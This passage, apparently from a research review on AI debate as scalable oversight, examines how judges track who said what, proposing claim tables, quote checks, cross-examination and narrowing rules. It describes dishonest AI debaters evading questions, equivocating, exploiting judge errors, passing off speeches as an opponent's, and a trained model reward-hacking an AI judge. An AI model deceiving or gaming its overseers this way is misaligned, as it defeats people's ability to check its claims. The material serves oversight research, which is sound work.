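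Khan and colleagues' software checked whether each quote was real by removing punctuation and capital letters from the quote and the story, then looking for an exact match. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. Michael and colleagues had used yellow for verified quotes, so a judge who moved from one system to the other could easily have trusted the wrong quotes.

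Judges need to know how much weight to give such marks. Khan and colleagues tested an AI judge on 150 questions by changing one side's verified quotes to unverified ones. With the original instructions, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests it ignored the marks. After the researchers explained the system more explicitly, the judge trusted a side less when its quotes were unverified.

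Verifying a quote confirms that the words are in the source, but not which side relied on them or whether that side used them fairly. Khan and colleagues found that consultants defending wrong answers often chose real passages that seemed to support their case and avoided those that would have exposed it as wrong. The judge's failure to obtain this missing evidence contributed to 74% of wrong verdicts in consultancies.

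A misleading fragment can also pass exact matching. When Khan and colleagues' software had to shorten an argument, it sometimes cut a quote off in the middle, added a closing quotation mark and sent the fragment for checking. The fragment could pass even if the cut changed the quote's meaning. Because the comparison ignores punctuation, a debater could also remove the quotation marks around a character's lie and present it as the narrator's statement.

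### What jurors and witnesses gain from notes

Courts have long debated whether jurors should take notes. In an experiment published in 1994, Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod randomly varied whether jurors in real trials across the United States could take notes. They found little benefit, but also little of the harm critics had feared, such as notes distracting jurors from the evidence.

Laboratory experiments have found clearer benefits, especially from structured notes. In 2014, the psychologist Lorraine Hope and two colleagues tested a "trial-ordered notebook", which has headings that follow the course of the trial and space for notes under each. Mock jurors who used it recalled more of the trial than those who wrote on blank paper.

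Craig Thorley and colleagues followed this up in 2016 by letting only some note-takers consult their notes during the memory test. Taking notes improved recall even among people who couldn't consult them, so the writing itself seems to have helped. People who could consult an ordered notebook they had filled in recalled the most. Access to notes gave no comparable advantage to people who had written on blank paper, perhaps because unstructured notes are harder to search.

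If a notebook had a heading for each speech, judges wouldn't need to write down who made each claim, since anything under A's second speech came from A. But these experiments measured how much of the trial people recalled, so they can't show whether the notebook reduces attribution errors.

Notes written afterwards can help too. In a 2023 study by Brown-Schmidt and three colleagues, one person in each pair wrote a memo soon after their conversation. A week later, the writers recalled more of the conversation than their partners, but what they recalled was no more accurate. A judge whose debate runs over several sessions could write a similar summary after each one. The judge would probably remember more claims, but might be just as likely to get a remembered claim wrong.

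### A place on the page for each speaker

Hope, Gabbert and colleagues, in *Who said what and when?*, tested a format for recording remembered statements in sequence. One group wrote each statement on a small card and arranged the cards along a line on a strip of cardboard, in the order in which people had spoken. A comparison group wrote an ordinary account in a booklet. The researchers told both groups to keep the statements in order and say who had made them.

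In the first experiment, 44 people listened to a staged conversation of about four and a half minutes between two bank robbers. The timeline group put cards with one robber's statements on the left, the other's on the right and any they couldn't attribute in the middle. They reported about twice as many details word for word as the booklet group (10.4 compared with 4.7) and made fewer mistakes about the order (5.0 compared with 8.1). The researchers didn't score attributions, but people had trouble telling the two male voices apart and left some cards in the middle.

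The next two experiments used film, so that people could see the speakers. In one, 40 people watched five activists plan an attack and reported on it 15 minutes later. In the other, 50 people watched three scenes from a television series about a biker gang on separate days, and reported on all three about five days after the last. The table shows how many statements, on average, each person recalled correctly, word for word or in gist, and how many they attributed to the right speaker.

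| Film and delay | Format | Statements recalled | Right speaker named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists, 15 minutes | Timeline | 10.5 | 4.1 | 39% |
| Activists, 15 minutes | Booklet | 8.4 | 0.95 | 11% |
| Biker gang, five days | Timeline | 15.8 | 8.2 | 52% |
| Biker gang, five days | Booklet | 10.0 | 3.2 | 32% |

The shares are rough because the researchers scored statements and attributions separately. They also can't be compared with the 90% accuracy of the overhearers in the Vanderbilt conversations, because that figure excludes statements for which people named no speaker. Here, those statements lower the share.

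This makes the advantage of the timeline hard to interpret. People in the booklet group may have known who was speaking and not bothered to write it down. The timeline group may also have worked for longer, since there was no time limit and Hope and colleagues didn't measure how long people took. The timeline group had filled in a form about each speaker's appearance, while the booklet group described the speakers in their own words. The form may have helped people remember who was who.

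The format could be useful in debate even if it only prompts people to write down what they already know. If judges have to give a side and a turn number with every reason, other people can easily check those reasons. A judge with a transcript can also look up the turn number, and may then find that the other side made the claim.

### The columns in a debate judge's notes

Judges of competitive debates commonly take notes in a format debaters call a flow, with one column for each speech. The judge writes each claim in shorthand and puts the reply beside it in the next column, so that a single argument runs across the page. A blank space beside a claim means that the other side hasn't answered it. The column a claim is in also shows who made it.

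No controlled experiment appears to have measured whether keeping a flow improves judges' verdicts or their attribution of claims. Judges have long used flows, which shows that they find them practical, but they rarely learn how often they would have made mistakes without one. Most of the people in Michael and colleagues' study were competitive debaters and probably knew the method. Judges without that training may find a long debate harder to follow.

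To keep a flow, a judge must recognise which claim each reply answers. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten language models and required each rebuttal to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it. The judging criteria also included whether a side had dropped an argument. The quotations were meant to stop debaters from ignoring or misrepresenting each other, and they would also let software match each reply to a claim. The experiment was about the debaters' confidence, so it didn't test whether these rules helped anyone judge the debates.

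### A claim table for the patch debate

A claim table has a row for each claim instead of a column for each speech. This is how one could look at the end of the patch debate:

| Row | Claim | Side | Turn | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program copies file names in several places, and one new check can't protect them all | B | 1 | A, turns 2 and 5 | Disputed |
| 2 | The check rejects every overlong name sent through the upload page | A | 2 | B, turn 3 | Disputed |
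| 3 | Names inside zip archives don't pass through the check | A | 2 | None | Concession; conflicts with row 7 |
| 4 | Few customers upload archives | A | 2 | None | Unanswered |
| 5 | The company tried the patch on only five names | B | 3 | A, turn 4 | Answered |
| 6 | One of the five names had 256 characters, and the program rejected it | A | 4 | None | Unanswered |
| 7 | The program now checks every file name it receives | A | 5 | None | Unanswered; conflicts with row 3 |
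| 8 | The company's previous patch for the same flaw failed | B | 6 | None | A had no turn left |

A judge who is mistakenly sure that B raised the problem with archives will see A's name in row 3 even without deciding to check. The table also makes contradictions easier to find. To see whether A contradicts itself, a judge could sort the table by side and compare only A's five claims, which form ten pairs, rather than all eight claims, which form 28.

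Deciding a claim's status takes judgment. The reply column is empty for five of the eight claims, for different reasons. B chose not to dispute that few customers upload archives, had no reason to dispute A's admission, and missed the chance to attack A's claim of full coverage. A couldn't answer the remark about the previous patch because the debate was over. If the table marked all five claims "unanswered", the judge might take every silence as agreement.

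The wording of each claim in the table matters as much as its status. If row 2 left out "sent through the upload page", it would create the same false contradiction as a misleading summary by B, so each row should link to the original words.

Debaters could use the status column too. In early trials without a judge who could comment, Michael and colleagues found that debaters weren't always sure whether they had refuted a point, and that opponents could bait them into arguing about it again. A shared record could show them which points still needed an answer.

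A claim table can itself become too long to read. If a debate of 30,000 words makes a new claim every 50 words, the table has 600 rows. The judge would then need to group the claims by topic or see only those relevant to the point in dispute, and either approach could hide a crucial admission.

### Colour, columns and argument maps

Giving each side its own colour could make the sides easier to tell apart. The best evidence comes from the basketball argument, where viewers were much better at remembering which team had said something when the teams wore different colours. The colours were always visible, so viewers saw them without any effort. In Hope and colleagues' experiment with the activists, both groups had coloured stickers to mark who had said what, but people in the booklet group still named the right speaker for only about one statement each. Software should therefore colour the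 speeches itself and mark verified quotes some other way, such as with a tick.

Separate columns give each side a fixed place on the screen, as messaging apps do. Hope and colleagues made their timeline vertical partly because it would resemble these apps, and people in a pilot test found the vertical layout easier to understand. People in the older experiment remembered speakers better when each speaker had a separate television monitor, which also suggests that position helps. Nobody appears to have tested two columns against one in an AI debate.

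An argument map shows each claim as a box, with lines to the claims it supports or attacks. In 2010, Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart found that students remembered more of an argument after studying it as a map than after reading it as text. But a map groups claims by what they support, which could make attribution harder. In the patch debate, A's admission about archives would appear beside B's objections, among the reasons to think the patch fails. A judge would take it for another of B's points unless the box showed A's name or colour.

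| Aid | Has anyone tested its effect on who said what? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A colour for each side | Yes, with team shirts | |
| A separate place for each speaker | Yes, with television monitors | |
| Timeline with cards | Yes, from memory and without a transcript (Hope and colleagues) | More details recalled word for word |
| Trial-ordered notebook | Apparently not | Mock jurors recalled more |
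| Columns for each speech (flow) | Apparently not | Long use by debate judges |
| Quotes in story order | No (Michael and colleagues) | Part of the judge's screen |
| Marks on verified quotes | No (Khan and colleagues) | AI judges used them after clear instructions |
| Argument map | Apparently not | Students recalled more of an argument |
| Claim table | Apparently not | Proposal only |

### If an AI keeps the table

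A judge who had to write 600 rows while following a technical argument would have little attention left for judging it. An AI could write the rows instead. Michael and colleagues suggest that AI assistance might make judges more accurate than those in their study. But the judge would then depend on a third AI as well as the two debaters.

Suppose the table includes a claim with probability $p$ and gives the right speaker with probability $t$. The judge believes the table whenever it includes the claim, and otherwise relies on memory, which is right with probability $s$. The judge then attributes the claim correctly with probability

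$$pt + (1-p)s.$$

For concessions with $s = 0.7$, a table that includes 90% of them and labels 98% of those correctly raises accuracy to about 95%. If the AI leaves out half the concessions, accuracy is only 84%. For ordinary claims with $s = 0.95$, a table that includes every claim but mislabels one in ten lowers accuracy to 90%.

An AI that summarises a debate could easily leave out concessions. A asserts in one confident sentence that the patch covers everything, but mentions the gap in archives only in passing. A summary of A's main points would include the claim of full coverage and might drop the concession. The formula may also understate the harm, because a judge who assumes the table is complete could conclude that neither side conceded anything.

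Experiments with other automated aids suggest judges would trust the table too much. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested people on a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task than people with it, who missed events the aid failed to point out and followed its advice even when other instruments showed it was wrong.

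Software can prevent most wrong labels without understanding the debate. The AI would copy a claim's exact words into the table and give the turn number. A program would then check that those words appear in that turn, as Khan and colleagues' software did with quotes from a story, and fill in the side itself. But if the AI copied a claim from B's sentence "A says the program checks every name", the program would wrongly label it as B's. Debaters would therefore have to mark quotations from each other, so that the program could trace the words to the turn where they first appeared.

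Software should set the speaker labels in the transcript, because a debater that could write its own labels could pass off a speech as the other side's. Michael and colleagues told GPT-4 that it would be disqualified for writing lines for the judge or the other debater. An instruction like this is weaker protection than a display that keeps the names outside the speeches.

Training debaters could make omissions from an AI's claim table more common. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to convince an AI judge without a critic, its reward kept rising while its solutions became less accurate, because it had learned to exploit the judge's errors. If verdicts depended on the claim table, debaters could similarly learn to word their admissions so that the AI left them out.

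One defence is to let both debaters contest the table. In the Pashkov debate, one side corrected the judge's written comment that it hadn't mentioned arms. A debater could correct a table in the same way. B has good reason to add a missing admission by A, and A has good reason to restore a missing condition in its own claim. But B failed to use the admission in turn 6 of the patch debate, so B might also fail to notice if the table left it out.

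The two sides would rarely agree on a claim's status. Prasad and Nguyen asked their AI debaters to estimate privately how likely they were to win. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the final ones, and in 62% of the debates both sides ended with estimates of at least 75%. Two debaters this confident would probably each insist that they had answered everything. Designers could let them dispute only errors that software can check, such as missing words or a wrong turn number, and leave the judge to decide whether a reply succeeds.

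Developers should also measure how many concessions the table misses before they rely on it. They could write debates that contain known admissions, some brief and easy to miss, and count how many the AI lists. The share of all claims that the table includes is a poor measure of this, because concessions are rare and a table could miss most of them while still including nearly every claim.

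## Debate rules that leave the judge less to remember

A claim table helps a judge follow a long debate, while different debate rules could leave the judge with less to follow. Researchers have tried several such rules, usually for other reasons, and apparently nobody has measured whether they reduce attribution errors.

### Word limits, simultaneous turns and questions

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters make short statements up to a fixed limit, which gives the judge fewer claims to keep track of. If a limit cuts one side's claims from ten to five, the number of pairs that could contradict each other falls from 45 to 10.

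But a tight length limit forces debaters to leave something out, and conditions and admissions are the easiest to drop. In the software-patch debate, A could omit both the words "sent through the upload page" and the remark about archives, and blame the limit. Barnes and colleagues found that debaters with only 250 characters couldn't explain unfamiliar concepts precisely, which left their claims open to several readings. Accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates held up when the arguments were about three times as long, so a very tight limit may do more harm than good.

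When both sides take their turns simultaneously, neither gains from answering a speech the other has just made. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater who went first could break the problem down in a misleading way and then fill in claims that were each true. The honest debater would then have to spend the debate attacking this breakdown instead of presenting a better one. The drawback of simultaneous turns is a longer gap between a claim and its reply.

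Two debaters can write at the same time, but a judge still reads one speech before the other. The judges in the study by Liu and colleagues did better when the correct side came first, though the stories may have caused the difference. If reading order was the cause, simultaneous writing won't help unless half the judges see A's speeches first and half see B's.

Judges who can ask questions don't have to rely on memory. A judge could ask A, "Do you accept that names inside archives escape the check?" and use the new answer. But if A evades the question, the judge has to remember whom they asked. Judges could avoid this by putting every question to both sides. However, Khan and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions did not make them more accurate, and Barnes and colleagues' early debates remained unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and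 spent about an hour on each debate.

### Arguing about one claim at a time

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Free-form debate failed because dishonest debaters kept avoiding the weak points in their arguments. When asked an awkward question, they pretended not to understand it or asked a new one. Debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases.

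The researchers therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute:

1. Both debaters give an answer at the same time, with smaller claims that support it.
2. Each debater objects to particular claims by the other, who can concede or contest each objection.
3. One contested claim becomes the whole subject of the next round, and the debaters split it again.
4. After the last round, the judge decides who is right about the final claim.

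Splitting a claim into parts and debating only one of them in each round can shrink a dispute quickly. If every claim splits into five parts, four rounds narrow a case that rests on 625 small claims to one of them.

In the patch debate, A would have to support "the patch removes the flaw" with claims such as "every file name passes through the check" and "the check rejects every overlong name". B would object to the first claim because of archives. If A conceded the objection, the concession would be on the record, so the judge wouldn't need to remember a passing remark from turn 2. If A contested it, the next round would be only about archives. The last round might be about whether one line of code measures a name before copying it, and the judge could forget the five test names and the previous patch.

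To make their test harder, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick which contested claim to pursue, so the honest debater has to choose objections carefully. If B also objected that five test names were too few, A could pick that dispute, and B might lose the debate over a minor point.

Even when a debate narrows, the judge may still have to remember earlier rounds. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of a dispute over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. One debater calls a brown patch the dog's ear, and the other calls it a collar on a white cat. The exchange continues until a debater contradicts its own answer or one of its earlier claims, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check. The judge needs to know what that debater said earlier to recognise a contradiction, but not to check a specific claim.

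People may also judge isolated steps poorly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

### Holding a debater to an earlier answer

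A judge who sees only the final claim may not notice that a debater has changed the meaning of a word during the debate. In the debate about prime numbers, the dishonest debater needed to find five primes up to 10, although there are only four. It counted three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7), which counts 5 twice. If the opponent attacked either count, the debater could choose the meaning of "between" that made that count true.

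Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination. A debater questions separate copies of its opponent, which can't communicate with each other, and may quote their answers to the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the current debate, asks whether a statement is true or false, and brings the answer back to the debate. In the debate over whether there are two primes between 5 and 10, the dishonest debater had to define "between 5 and 10" and chose a meaning that excluded 5. That left only 7, so the claim of two primes was false.

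A could use the same trick in turn 5 of the patch debate by saying that the program checks every file name it "receives". If "receives" covers only names sent through the upload page, the claim is true but doesn't show that the patch is complete. If it also covers names inside archives, the claim would show this, but it is false. B could ask a copy of A, "Does 'receives' include names inside archives?" If the copy says yes, B can attack the claim as false, and if it says no, B can point out that the claim doesn't cover archives. If A later gives a different answer, B can show the judge both answers.

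The judge then doesn't have to remember how A used the word three rounds ago, because B puts the old answer next to the new one. But B has to think of the question. In the patch debate, B overlooked A's admission even though it was in the transcript, and could just as easily have failed to cross-examine A about it. A debater could also abuse the rule by asking something so obscure that two copies of an honest opponent would answer differently.

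In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. In practice, Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but they were still revising their rules and had not tested it in a controlled experiment.

Cross-examination also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Michael and colleagues describe as long arguments with many parts that both debaters know are wrong, though neither can confidently say where the mistake is. If an argument stands until someone finds its flaw, the liar wins even when the judge attributes every claim correctly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes to address this with prover–estimator debate, in which one AI breaks its case into smaller claims and the other gives each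 a probability. UK AISI discusses this format in a 2025 sketch of how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. But unlike cross-examination, the format doesn't stop a debater from defining a term differently in different claims, so UK AISI hopes to combine the two.

### How little a judge would have to read

Narrowing raises the question of how much of a debate a judge needs to read at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer it for an idealised judge. Their count of the bits that a verifier must read, called debate query complexity (DQC), covers the question and the transcript together. It is the smallest number that is enough in a debate that the honest side can always win, however long the transcript. Their main theorem is

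$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with the addition of a fixed hint of polynomial length for each length of question. The theorem means that whenever a debate of polynomial length can settle a problem, some debate can settle it while the verifier reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of $n$.

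The proof uses a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the computation that would check the debate. Bob either accepts them all or points to one step he says is wrong. The verifier reads which step Bob chose, then that step's result and its two inputs, so it reads at most $\log_2 m + 3$ bits for a computation of $m$ steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits needs about 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is close to the minimum for any function that depends on every bit of the question. But their proof guarantees that 23 queries are enough when the checking computation takes $n$ steps, 43 when it takes $n^2$ and 63 when it takes $n^3$. Even 63 is very few for a computation of $10^{18}$ steps, although Alice would have to write out every step.

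A human judge would need far more than 63 bits, which hold only seven letters at eight bits each. The verifier needs so few because each bit has a fixed meaning known to all parties in advance. Its position shows which step it belongs to and whether Alice or Bob wrote it, so the verifier can't attribute it to the wrong side. A judge who reads "names inside archives don't pass through it" has to find out what "it" refers to, what the program does with archives and who is speaking. The judge may have to read several pages to understand the few words that decide a debate.

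The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a verifier that never makes a mistake. A verifier that misread one bit in a hundred would read all 23 bits correctly only 79% of the time. Nobody has shown that debates between real language models need so little inspection, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Letting the experts settle the dispute

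The judge would have even less to follow if the two AIs could settle most of their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Two AI experts began with different answers. In each of up to five turns, they looked for the crux (the premise or step their disagreement depended on), then kept their own answer or adopted the other's. An AI judge saw the exchange and gave the final answer.

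The researchers used 620 questions on which exactly one expert was right at the start. They report an average gain of 12.9% over debate, but the rise from 49.2% to 62.1% is 12.9 percentage points, or about 26% in relative terms. All the judges were AI models, and the main results come from two weak ones, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Experts | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Two separate arguments | Stronger expert alone |
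|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 56.5% | 59.3% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 46.3% | 67.6% | 54.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 49.2% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 64.6% |

Debate was easy to beat here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who guessed at random would have scored 50%. Always trusting the stronger expert would have beaten both methods on average, but a developer would have to know which expert was stronger.

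The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had almost nothing left to decide, because the experts nearly always reached agreement. It accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. It didn't need to keep track of the two sides, but it also didn't catch the experts' mistakes. On about a third of the questions, both experts settled on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They assume that the experts are generally reliable and cooperative, but debate is meant for cases in which developers can't assume this.

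The advantage also disappeared with better judges. When the researchers ranked judges by how well they did without help, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest group and lost by about 3 points with the two stronger groups.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, judges scored 57% to 58% after reading separate arguments from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but only 35% to 44% with either interactive method. Jiang and colleagues suggest that having to follow several rounds may have hurt the judges more than the interaction helped. For disagreement resolution, a simpler explanation is that the two experts often agreed on the wrong answer. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with people to learn whether human judges have the same trouble following the rounds.

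### Errors that debaters can learn to find

Under all these rules, a person still makes some judgments and will sometimes be wrong. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training. If a judge gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong, a debater who deserves to win still wins 90% of the time, so training continues to favour honesty. But training will reward debaters for exploiting a systematic error, such as judges regularly failing to notice when a debater denies a gap it admitted earlier.

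Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to cope with some systematic errors in a 2025 post for UK AISI. He assumes that the human judge $H$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, in places nobody knows:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[H(x)\text{ is wrong}] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probability of each question $x$. Alice then argues for a statement, and Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions with total probability at most $\varepsilon$. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up even when the errors are in the worst possible places.

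A reader of the post pointed out that if $\mu$ covers a very wide range of questions, those that matter to any one debate may make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. Bob could then overwrite every answer Alice needs, so she couldn't win even when she was right.

Irving points out another problem, which is that $\mu$ could describe the questions people normally face or the questions that trained debaters bring them. Suppose 2% of ordinary questions depend on who made a concession. Judges get 45% of these wrong, as in the bridge debate, and make no other mistakes. Their overall error rate is

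$$0.02 \times 0.45 = 0.009,$$

which satisfies the assumption for $\varepsilon = 1\%$. If debaters learn to make half of all final questions depend on a concession, the error rate rises to 22.5%, although the judges are no worse than before.

Attribution errors don't fit Irving's assumption well, because they are most likely on concessions and so are partly predictable. The effects of rhetoric that Liu and colleagues measured may be predictable too. Trained debaters could discover such patterns without being told to look for them.

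Developers can also look for attribution errors. Irving leaves errors in known places to other remedies, and an obvious remedy for attribution errors is to show the speaker's name with every claim. Another reader asked how anyone could estimate $\varepsilon$ for questions whose true answers nobody knows. One reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Attribution errors are unusually easy to measure because the transcript shows who made each claim. A developer could ask judges who made each of a hundred claims, including plenty of concessions, and count the mistakes.

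UK AISI also suggests letting debaters block kinds of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. An honest debater could use this to avoid a question that depends on a judge's memory. But in the patch debate, A might use it to block the question about archives. Liu and colleagues propose a milder rule under which judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they give a verdict. This checklist might lead a judge to look for a missing reply, but they haven't tested it.

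### When the person gets the check wrong

Breaking a dispute into small checks helps only if people can carry them out. Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens when people sometimes can't. In their model, a single AI defends a claim and a person tests it with a series of checks, rejecting the claim after one failed check and accepting it after enough passes.

Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and $c$ the lowest probability that the person does so. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

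$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

These limits multiply over several checks, so each added check makes a false claim less likely to pass them all. But the person has to carry out every check correctly to be sure of accepting a true claim, so adding checks also gives true claims more chances to fail.

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). A person can redo the whole multiplication or run five quick random tests, each of which exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. The aim is to accept a false answer at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

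| Method | False answer accepted | True answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

Only the quick tests are sure to meet both targets. But the researchers chose the human error rates for illustration, and no people took part in the study. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would meet both targets too.

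Small checks can also be useless if each one is unlikely to find the error. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements but fails one, and a person checks requirements at random with 90% reliability. The person would need more than 300 checks to limit the chance of wrongly accepting the schedule to 5%, and would almost certainly make a mistake in that many checks. In a debate, an able opponent could name the failed requirement, so the judge would need only one check.

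The limit $c$ has to hold in every situation that the AI can create, including one designed to confuse the person. An average, such as the Vanderbilt overhearers' 90%, is not enough, because a debater could pick the kind of remark that people most often get wrong. Suppose the judge has to check whether A contradicted itself, and a correctly done check always catches a contradiction. With the attribution rates from the bridge debate, a judge working from memory would do the check correctly about 52% of the time, so a contradiction could go unnoticed in up to 48% of cases. If B put the two statements side by side with A's name on both, and the judge could compare them correctly 99% of the time, that figure would fall to 1%.
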